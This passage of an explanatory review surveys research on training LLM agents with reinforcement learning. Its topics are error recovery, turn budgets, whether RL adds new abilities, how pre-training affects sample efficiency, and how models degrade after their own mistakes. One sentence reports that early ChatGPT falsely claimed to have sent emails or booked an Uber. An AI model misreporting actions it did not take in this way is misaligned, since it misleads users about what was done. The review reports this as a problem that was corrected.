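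A lower score for single steps may not reflect worse judgement. An agent with ten submissions has enough attempts to submit a rough program early and see which tests fail. In FrozenLake, the exact value is calculated as if the agent will make no later mistakes, so keeping a safe distance from the holes earns no extra score, though it might be sensible for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish such strategies from carelessness.

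Another weakness is that the errors were injected, and Zhu and colleagues describe them as proxies for natural ones. After a natural mistake, the agent usually has to overrule its own argument for the mistake, which is still in the context, whereas an injected random move comes with no argument. Zhu and colleagues therefore also collected 191 real tool-call errors from BFCL, about half from each model, and had both models take the next action. The trained model corrected 41.4 per cent of the errors, and the starting model corrected 27.2 per cent. This supports the finding about recovery, at least for errors that an agent can fix in one step.

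By contrast, Li and Cai, whose results also came partly from BFCL, found that ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed the share of errors that their agent repaired. Different measurement methods may explain part of the disagreement. Li and Cai measured how often each agent recovered from its own errors, while Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same errors. An agent that has learned to avoid simple errors is left with harder ones, so its recovery rate can stay the same even if it has become better at recovering. But Li and Cai's agent also made fewer errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training does not improve ordinary steps.

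The training method matters too. GiGPO relies on repeated states to assign credit to individual steps. In FrozenLake, where states often repeat, it improved both ordinary steps and recovery, but it did not consistently improve ordinary steps in DeepCoder-MT, where repeats are rare. The weakness in ordinary steps may therefore come more from crude credit assignment than from multi-step training itself.

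### When turns run short

An agent that relies on recovering from errors needs enough turns to do so. Zhu and colleagues tested this by varying the interaction budget, the maximum number of turns allowed. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's chance of succeeding in at least one of eight attempts. BudgetMix is their modified training method.

| Success within eight attempts (%) | Quarter budget: start | Quarter budget: GRPO | Quarter budget: BudgetMix | Full budget: start | Full budget: GRPO | Full budget: BudgetMix |
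|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

GRPO raised scores by 4 to 13 points with the full turn budget, but brought no gains with a quarter of it. The larger model's score on DeepCoder-MT fell from 42.8 to 31.5 per cent. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but an agent could in principle solve a DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL task with its first submission.

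BudgetMix varies the turn budget during training without changing the reward. For each task, the program picks one of ten limits, from 10 to 100 per cent of the full budget, and tells the agent its total and remaining turns. An attempt that runs out of turns earns no reward. The limits range from enough turns for several repairs to so few that the agent has to get the task right almost immediately.

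BudgetMix outperformed the usual training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the budget, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters, averaged over both model sizes and three training algorithms. With the full budget, it did about as well or slightly better. In DeepCoder-MT, it also stopped most of the decline in the quality of single actions.

Part of the gain at small budgets may come from familiarity, because the prompt states the limit and an agent trained only with the full budget had never seen a small one. The improvement in single actions suggests that BudgetMix did more than make small limits familiar, although the agent may also have learned to submit fewer rough drafts.

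This dependence on spare turns would matter on much longer tasks. In the two-state model of slips and recoveries, faster recovery made almost no difference after 1,000 steps, because the outcome depended on irreversible errors. If training makes an agent better at repairs but slightly worse at ordinary steps, the training could help over dozens of steps but do little over thousands. Zhu and colleagues' longest budget was 70 moves on a small grid, so we can't tell from their data whether this happens.

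### New abilities or better odds

An agent may succeed more often because it has learned to do something new, or because it more reliably does what it could already do. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by giving each agent many attempts at each problem. If the starting model can solve a problem at all, it should succeed at least once given enough attempts.

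Their measure, pass@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to $T$ rounds of interaction. They make $n$ attempts at a problem, count the successes $c_T$, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}(k,T)=1-\binom{n-c_T}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ fail. With two successes in 64 attempts, pass@(8,T) is about 24 per cent. When $k$ equals 64, one success gives a score of 1.

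All the agents came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already tuned model, and answered questions by searching ten paragraphs. Zhai and colleagues used 200 questions for training. Half asked for a comparison, which needs two independent searches. The other half were chained. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is. One copy of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning on an example solution for each question. Another learned by GRPO on the same questions, with a reward only for the exact answer. The GRPO training took about 55 hours on a single graphics processor. The control was a set of mathematics problems that neither copy trained on and that allowed no searching.

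| | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: solved at least once in 64 attempts, of 100 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Chained: solved at least once in 64 attempts, of 100 | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Mathematics: solved at least once in 64 attempts, of 100 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison: success per attempt | 18.6% | 39.8% | 27.8% |
| Chained: success per attempt | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |

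On chained questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the agent's single-attempt success rate but increased the number of questions it could solve at all. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training extended what the agent can do. On comparison questions, reinforcement learning improved both measures, and supervised fine-tuning had the highest single-attempt success rate.

These counts are too small to be strong evidence. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved five chained questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on one that the starting model had solved. If each of those six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned agent solved five more mathematics problems than the starting model, though its training contained no mathematics, so a change of this size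 can occur without relevant practice. Failing all 64 attempts also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time will often fail 64 times in a row.

The contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is stronger. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine chained questions that the fine-tuned agent didn't, while the fine-tuned agent solved only one that the other didn't. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning also made the agent's searches far less varied. In 64 attempts at a chained question, the starting model used 40 different sequences of searches on average, the agent trained by reinforcement learning 46, and the fine-tuned agent 15. However, the example solutions used for fine-tuning all followed a fixed pattern, so more varied examples might have reduced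 the variety less.

More turns didn't always help. On comparison questions, the starting model succeeded in 31.6 per cent of attempts with a limit of two searches but in only 18.6 per cent with a limit of five. The agent trained by reinforcement learning fell from 29.9 to 27.8 per cent. It was slightly behind the starting model with two searches, and its advantage with five came from making better use of the extra searches. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' findings on budgets.

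### Why chained tasks might differ from mathematics

Yue and colleagues found that the starting model catches up with the trained one on mathematics problems answered in one reply if both get enough attempts. Zhai and colleagues found that the gap between the starting and trained models widens with more attempts on chained questions, and suggest that the results differ because of the structure of the task.

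A mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, so each attempt is a new chance to write the whole solution. To answer a chained question, the agent needs a name that appears only in the result of its first search. If it regularly misuses that result, further attempts tend to fail in the same way. Zhai and colleagues examined the five questions that only the agent trained by reinforcement learning could solve. The starting model found the right first paragraph but then rephrased its original question, searched too narrowly, or picked the wrong name. The trained agent usually copied the right name straight into its next search.

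This explanation is plausible but untested. Steps in a long mathematical solution also depend on earlier ones, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every attempt at a problem. The unchanged mathematics score doesn't test the explanation, because it shows only that training on search didn't affect performance in mathematics. A proper test would apply the same training to both kinds of problem.

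Zhu and colleagues support the finding itself more broadly. In all four of their environments, the trained models continued to outperform the starting models as the number of attempts rose to 128. The result also held on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and when PPO or GiGPO replaced GRPO.

They also measured how likely the trained model's commands were under the starting model. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model gave the trained model's commands an average negative log-probability of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for its own. The trained model's commands were therefore typically about seven times less likely, which is a modest difference for a single command but multiplies over a sequence. If 20 commands in a row each had this gap, the starting model would be nearly $10^{17}$ times less likely to produce the sequence than a typical one of its own. Training can thus make a model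 commonly produce long sequences of actions that the starting model would almost never produce, even though the starting model might have taken each individual action.

For whole attempts, Zhu and colleagues added up the difference in log-probability between the two models:

$$\sum_{i}\left[\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(r_i\mid h_i)-\log\pi_{\text{start}}(r_i\mid h_i)\right]$$

where $r_i$ is everything the agent wrote in turn $i$, including its reasoning, and $h_i$ is the history before it. The total reached about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts. That is less impressive than it looks, since any model's attempts are on average more likely under that model than under another, and changes of wording count as much as changes of plan.

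The figure for the starting model's own successful attempts, about 26, is more informative because it shows that the trained model gave these attempts a higher probability than the starting model did. Training therefore worked at least partly by making the starting model's occasional successes more common. Zhai and colleagues similarly argue that, in their search agent, reinforcement learning shifted probability towards strategies that the starting model already used occasionally, and added few new ones.

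## Training experiments: how pre-training cuts the experience reinforcement learning needs

If reinforcement learning works partly by making a model's occasional successes more common, a model that already succeeds more often should need less of it. Schulman similarly predicted that a better model would need only a little data to learn how to recover from errors. Patel asked him for the strongest evidence he had seen of such generalisation.

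Schulman gave three examples from post-training. An assistant fine-tuned only on English also behaves sensibly in Spanish, although it sometimes replies in the wrong language. Fine-tuning on text alone also produces reasonable behaviour with images. Finally, early versions of ChatGPT falsely claimed to have sent an email or called an Uber. After OpenAI added "something like 30 examples" in which the model explained that it couldn't do such a thing, the model also became more honest about abilities that the examples didn't mention.

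Schulman's recollections are weak evidence for his claim about recovery. He said he didn't remember the exact number of examples, and because Patel had asked for compelling cases, failures to generalise would not have come up. He also didn't compare a stronger model with a weaker one, which he would need to do to support the claim. And a model can admit a limitation in much the same way whatever the user asks for, but to recover from an error it has to choose a repair that fits what went wrong.

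### Chess models with more and less pre-training

A proper test has to vary the pre-training and keep the later training the same. This is very expensive with large language models, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, a chess website. The models' vocabulary consisted of 81 tokens for describing moves and included no English.

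Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In the last stage, the models were trained with GRPO to solve chess puzzles. The model made a move, the program played the opponent's reply, and the model moved again. The reward was 1 if every move was the best one, and the first wrong move ended the attempt with a reward of 0.

Shen and colleagues ran 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, using models of four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting unseen human games, closely predicted the final puzzle score. The rank correlation was −0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning they considered and −0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted these final scores better than it predicted the scores just before reinforcement learning, so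 part of the benefit of good pre-training appeared only after reinforcement learning.

They summarised the results in a formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the puzzle score, $L$ is the pre-training loss, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, at which the score is $f(L)$. The slope $g$ is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$. $g$ grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens $T$, and depended less on the number of parameters $N$.

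Suppose one model scores 40 per cent at the reference amount and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while a better pre-trained model scores 50 per cent and gains 10 points. The first model would need 100 times the reference amount to reach 50 per cent, while the second could reach 40 per cent with a tenth of it.

Good pre-training therefore made reinforcement learning more efficient, but it didn't make a small amount of reinforcement learning the best choice. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of computing power that the best runs used for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. It was better to improve the starting model first when the budget was small, but as the budget grew, further pre-training helped less and more practice on puzzles became worthwhile. Extrapolating from their formula, Shen and colleagues estimated the best share at about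 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model and 28 per cent for one with 680 million.

These results concern success in a single attempt. The chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning for the larger models, and sometimes fell slightly. Spending computing power on more pre-training often raised this chance more than spending the same amount on reinforcement learning. Changes in the probabilities of individual moves help explain this. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move that had a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

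Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in mathematics, using a 1-billion-parameter language model. They saved 14 versions at points from 10 to 200 billion tokens of pre-training, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions with more pre-training again scored higher and improved faster. All 14 came from a single pre-training run, so this is only early evidence that the pattern extends beyond chess.

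The close link with loss may depend on the chess models all having learned from the same kind of games. Loss may be less useful for comparing models that learned from different data, for instance when one dataset contains many recoveries and another contains few. The link therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the coverage principle, according to which loss can be a misleading guide to what a model will find in many attempts. The chess puzzles can't test recovery, because a model never gets to continue after a wrong move. Even after reinforcement learning, the models struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

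### Larger models, repeated problems and a single example

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model instead. They took models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in both purely pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions, and trained them on mathematics with a reward for correct answers. Larger models made fewer errors after training on the same number of problems. The relationship was

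$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

where $L$ is now the share of test problems the model gets wrong, $D$ is the number of training problems, and $E(N)$ sets the starting level. The learning rate in this sense, $k$, rises with the number of parameters $N$ but can't exceed $K_{\max}$. It reaches half of that limit when $N$ equals the constant $N_0$, three-quarters at three times $N_0$, and 90 per cent at nine times $N_0$. In the experiments, the advantage of further size shrank noticeably above 32 billion parameters. The same form of equation fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

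This supports Schulman's expectation that better models are more sample efficient, at least in mathematics. It also suggests that the improvement has limits, but Tan and colleagues tested no models larger than 72 billion parameters, so they couldn't check whether the levelling-off continues beyond that size.

The researchers then kept the total amount of training fixed but used fewer different problems, repeating each one more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no clear harm, while 100 led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training problems at the expense of new ones. A model can thus learn from a small collection of problems, but the experiment didn't reduce the amount of experience it learned from, because it made new attempts each time a problem was repeated. For long projects, a small collection would spare developers the work of building many tasks, but they would still have to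 wait for all the attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single maths problem. One problem contains very little mathematics, so a general improvement from practising it must come mostly from what the model already knows. That would fit Schulman's view, but the model may also have learned something trivial, such as a better format for its answers.

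To check whether a model is learning from its reward, researchers can use spurious rewards, which are given at random or even for wrong answers. If the model still improves, the reward can't have taught it which answers are correct. The training may just have made it settle on an approach it already favoured that happens to suit the test. Improvement from a single example is therefore good evidence of sample efficiency only if it clearly exceeds what the same model gains from a spurious reward.

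The mathematical training helped little in other subjects, which is a second problem for Schulman's view. Tan and colleagues found only marginal gains on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The larger models learned mathematics more efficiently than the smaller ones, but what they learned did not transfer better to other subjects.

### How rare examples can be enough

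Schulman suggested that a strong model needs little reinforcement learning to recover from errors because even a couple of examples in the pre-training data might be enough. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work in a very simple task, in which the model receives a string of 50 bits and must output whether the number of ones is odd or even.

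Some of the training examples give only the answer, while others work through the string bit by bit. A model learns the worked solutions quickly but learns almost nothing from the bare answers, because finding the answer in one step is extremely hard. After more than 10 million examples, a quarter of them worked solutions, a small model trained from scratch still performed at chance when it always gave its most probable response, which was to guess the answer without working through the string.

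The model had learned the method, though. A quarter of the responses sampled from it were worked solutions, and these were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of its most probable response to 100 per cent within a few updates.

If each round of training makes the model imitate only its correct attempts, worked solutions soon outnumber guesses. Of 100 attempts, 25 are worked solutions, which all succeed, and 75 are guesses, about half of which succeed. Worked solutions make up 40 per cent of the successes, so that becomes their share of attempts in the next round. Their share then rises to 57 and 73 per cent. The ratio of worked solutions to guesses doubles every round, so worked solutions that started at 1 per cent of attempts would pass 50 per cent after seven rounds.

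Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of how rare the worked solutions are, provided they aren't exponentially rare in the length of the string. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of short and long mathematics solutions. But when reinforcement learning began too early in pre-training, the resulting model sometimes couldn't solve new strings.

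Error recovery could spread in the same way if a model has learned it from pre-training text and attempts that include it succeed more often. But the model in this experiment used the rare method perfectly every time it tried. An agent that seldom tries to recover may also do it badly, which would leave training a much smaller advantage to amplify. Real software projects also have no method that always works.

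### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model do more of what it already does, pre-training sets the limit on what the model can learn. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for roughly this view, because base models often catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts at a problem.

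Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the opposite view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught models individual functions but withheld examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and this ability carried over to new settings.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results don't conflict, because the models started from different positions. Qu describes a model's position on a task with two measurements. The first is whether it ever finds a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, for instance 64. The second is how reliably it performs each step when someone tells it which step to take and supplies the correct input:

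$$\hat c(x)=\min_j q_j(x)$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the chance of performing step $j$ of task $x$ correctly. The formula takes the minimum because a single missing skill can block the whole solution. The two measurements give three cases:

- In amplification, the model can perform the steps and sometimes finds a complete solution. Reinforcement learning makes its success more reliable, as Yue and colleagues found.
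- In composition-limited tasks, the model can perform every step but rarely or never puts them together. Reinforcement learning can teach the combination, as Yuan and colleagues found, but only if an attempt occasionally succeeds.
- In acquisition-limited tasks, the model lacks at least one of the steps and probably needs demonstrations or further pre-training first.

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. If the task is to apply F, then G, then F to 58214, the correct steps are 82145, 12145 and 21451. The model gets a reward only if everything is right. Qu gave copies of a model different supervised practice, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, an already tuned model, on 150 new combinations of two to four operations.

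| Supervised practice | F alone (%) | G alone (%) | Success per attempt, before → after RL (%) | Solved within 64 attempts, before → after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 100 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 97 | 0 | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 |
| F and G | 100 | 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 100 | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
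| F and G, then 300 combinations | 100 | 100 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

The copy that had practised F and G separately was composition-limited. It performed both operations perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it earned no rewards to learn from during reinforcement learning. After 100 examples of combinations, it succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2 per cent. It also then solved many problems that it had failed 64 times in a row before reinforcement learning. After 300 examples, reinforcement learning mostly amplified what the copy could already do, since it could already solve nearly nine problems in ten within 64 attempts.

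Training on the same 100 examples didn't help the copy that hadn't learned G. Qu found this contrast in all three models tested. It illustrates, in a small controlled experiment, Schulman's claim that existing abilities reduce the data needed to learn a new one. But the better-prepared copy had already needed training examples to learn G, and those count against the saving.

Very few successes can be enough to start the process. Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, also never solved a test problem after practising F and G separately, yet reinforcement learning raised its success rate to an average of 47.6 per cent. This was possible because, according to the training logs, it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each.

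Qu's second measurement is less well supported than the first. The Qwen copy that had practised F and then 300 combinations sometimes used G correctly in a complete solution, although it always failed when asked for G alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether testing single steps improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions. The second measurement would be even harder in real projects, which can be divided into steps in many ways.

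Still, the scheme fits the chess results, which showed amplification on easy puzzles and something more on hard ones. It also suggests when recovery might take little training to teach. A coding agent may be able to read an error message, find the faulty line and correct it when asked to do each step, but never start a repair by itself. That agent would be composition-limited, and a modest number of complete recoveries might be enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

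Qu also cites related evidence from Gandhi and colleagues (2025), who studied reasoning habits such as checking one's work and backtracking. Models that lacked these habits improved less under identical reinforcement learning. Further pre-training on text rich in these habits made the later gains from reinforcement learning much larger. Backtracking within a written solution is similar to recovering from errors in a long task, but not the same. Still, this is the kind of dependence on pre-training data that Schulman had in mind.

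### Whether recovery carries over to new environments

Most of this evidence comes from short problems with answers that a program can check, not from long tasks in which mistakes persist. To support Schulman's claim, experiments need to show that an agent that learns to recover from mistakes in one environment can then recover from them in another.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between environments, though not recovery specifically. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments: online shopping, web search, a crafting game, household tasks or a grid world. They then tested each agent in all five.

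| Average gain in success or score (points) | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment used for training | 50.7 | 41.5 |
| In the other four environments | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Transfer was therefore usually positive but small, and the larger model transferred no better on average, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Transfer also varied widely between pairs of environments. Training on search raised the larger model's shopping score by 18.5 points, probably because both tasks reward precise queries. Training in the grid world, which lists the valid actions at every step, lowered its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent had learned to depend on the list.

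One of their examples does concern recovery. Two agents failed on their first search. The agent trained on search made its queries more specific and eventually found the answer, while the agent trained on household tasks repeated nearly the same search until it failed. A single example can't show how common this is, but it illustrates why recovery may transfer poorly. The second agent needed to know how to improve its query, and moving objects around a house doesn't teach that.

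Two other papers found that lessons from errors stay fairly specific. *When to Intervene?* reports that agents that had recovered from an error were better at recovering from later errors of the same type within the task, but it found limited evidence of this for different types. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) studied agents that try to improve using only their own failures. They often learned to repair the failures they had seen, but this rarely helped with new tasks. Learning from successful attempts helped much more.

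The most direct and encouraging test is *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had several agents carry out long tasks on a desktop computer, collected the failures, and traced each one back to the mistake that caused it. An already tuned Qwen model with 35 billion parameters then continued from a point at or after the mistake, with hints about what had gone wrong. If it couldn't finish the task, a stronger model took over. The researchers kept the continuations that completed the task, removed the hints, and trained the Qwen model on 8,577 of these recoveries, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

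When it resumed its own failed attempts, the model noticed 19.9 per cent of the errors before training and 35.2 per cent afterwards. A control model trained on the same number of tokens from successful attempts at the same tasks reached 23.6 per cent, so most of the gain came from training on recoveries. This is consistent with the finding that models learn more from successes than from failures, because every recovery in the training data ended in success.

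Noticing an error was much easier than repairing it. When the model resumed immediately after the mistake, it completed the task in at least one of three tries in 4.7 per cent of cases, up from 1.2 per cent before training. When it resumed 20 or more steps later, it never completed the task, with or without the training.

The trained model could also repair other agents' mistakes. Starting right after errors by Kimi-K3, a larger open model, it completed 16.6 per cent of the tasks within three tries, compared with 11.6 per cent for Kimi-K3 itself. This comparison doesn't show how much the recovery training contributed, because it doesn't include the Qwen model before training. On Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites outside the training environment, the model's success within three tries rose from 24.1 to 34.9 per cent. Those attempts started from scratch, so the improvement may come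 from making fewer mistakes rather than recovering from more of them.

Hu and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that training on recoveries helps outside the original environment, but they needed far more data than Schulman's 30 examples. Their recoveries averaged 60 steps each, including the steps before the repair, or about half a million steps in total. To find out whether a stronger model needs less data, researchers would have to train models of different strengths on increasing numbers of recoveries in one environment, then count how many errors each model repairs in another.

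## Tests of trained models: their own mistakes and unusual situations

Researchers can test finished models by confronting them with a mistake or an unexpected situation and measuring how much worse they do. This is much cheaper than training several models just to compare how they recover. Such tests can show whether more capable models cope better, as Schulman expected, but usually not which part of their training explains the difference.

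### Keeping a running total

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested how well models keep a running total. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to the total. If the first three words are "river" (62), "chair" (−40) and "apple" (17), the correct totals are 62, 22 and 39. Because the model is given the plan and all the facts it needs, any failure comes from carrying out the steps.

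The researchers first had Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. For a model that stayed 99 per cent accurate on every turn, the chance would not have fallen to 50 per cent until about turn 69. Larger models sustained faultless runs for longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

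To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the context did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this further drop self-conditioning, because a model that has learned to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled an error-free history of 100 turns almost perfectly, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

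Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The test scores each addition separately, so it measures whether old mistakes lead to new ones, not whether the model goes back to correct them.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may do better because their earlier reasoning is removed from the context, so they think about each turn afresh. A model without thinking also did better when it could see only the most recent turns, which supports the second reason. The experiment didn't compare copies of a model with and without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the two explanations. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well.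 The Gemma models improved at first but filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic errors while checking.

Thinking also let models do more steps in one reply. Given a whole list of words at once, and with at least 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These results are from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations of models.

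The task is artificial and has only one correct answer at each turn, so Sinha and colleagues also read another team's notes on failed agent attempts. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on a shopping test and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because an agent that doesn't know how to solve a task will also repeat its mistakes.

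### Reasoning models with wrong drafts

Thinking does not protect models from earlier errors in every setting. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table shows average results over four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 problems in all.

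| Accuracy (%) | No draft | One incorrect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 |

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions also resembled the wrong draft more closely than solutions they wrote without seeing a draft. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error. On one problem set, its accuracy after an incorrect draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, but remained below the 51.9 per cent it reached without a draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

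Sinha and colleagues' task shows the model its old totals, which contain no reasoning, whereas Cheng and colleagues' shows it a draft with a whole line of reasoning about the same problem. An agent halfway through a project is probably closer to the second case, because its context is full of its own earlier attempts. Performance fell far less for the leading commercial models than for the open ones, which fits Schulman's expectation. Among the open models, however, Cheng and colleagues found that size made little difference.

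Models correct some errors partway through a reply. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in a chain of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then had the model continue from there. It reports that models openly fixed the error in 27 per cent of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45 per cent, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 per cent. A simpler scoring rule put that last share at 43 per cent, so the figures depend on the scoring method.

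Planted errors may also be a poor substitute for the errors models make themselves. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to correct planted errors and found that this did little to help them correct their own. Even when a model detected its mistake, it often repeated the same wrong step.

### Counting until it fails

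Dai and Fan of Stanford used an even simpler task in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026). The model has to count the items in a list such as "a, a, a, a". The researchers tested more than a hundred model variants and lengthened the list until each one stopped counting reliably.

Every model counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. Past that point, the answers were often round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away. Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake at 27 items, then kept answering 60 and later 100. Every model failed at lengths far below the amount of text it can read. Reasoning variants used several times as many tokens but did little better overall, and some did worse.

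Dai and Fan conclude that a model counts by passing through a limited series of internal states as it reads, like a person counting on their fingers, and guesses once it has used them all. In Gemma, they could read the count from the model's internal activity while its answers were right. This signal and the answers became unreliable at the same length.

This result is probably compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that thinking greatly extends the number of exact steps, because the tasks differ in how much a model can write down. In the addition task, each number belongs to a distinct word, so the model can write a subtotal after every word. A row of identical letters has nothing to mark the model's place, and a model that loses count while reading can't easily recover the count by writing more. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same models on both tasks.

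Dai and Fan's test is too narrow to support their broader conclusion that fluent models can't be relied on to follow rules. An agent that can run code could count the letters with a one-line program, and the test gives the model no feedback that might prompt it to try again. The test does show that a model that succeeds on shorter inputs won't necessarily succeed on longer ones, because it can suddenly become unreliable as inputs get longer.

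### Tools that fail or change

Edge cases can derail an agent that has made no mistake so far. To test for this, researchers take a task that agents can normally solve and change one thing about it.

*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) made tool calls fail at random, as they would in a network timeout. A failure rate of 10 per cent noticeably lowered scores at every task length and difficulty, and a rate of 30 per cent lowered them further. By contrast, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed attempts at office software tasks. Its agents generally recovered from individual tool errors, and their failed attempts generally had other causes, such as getting stuck in loops.

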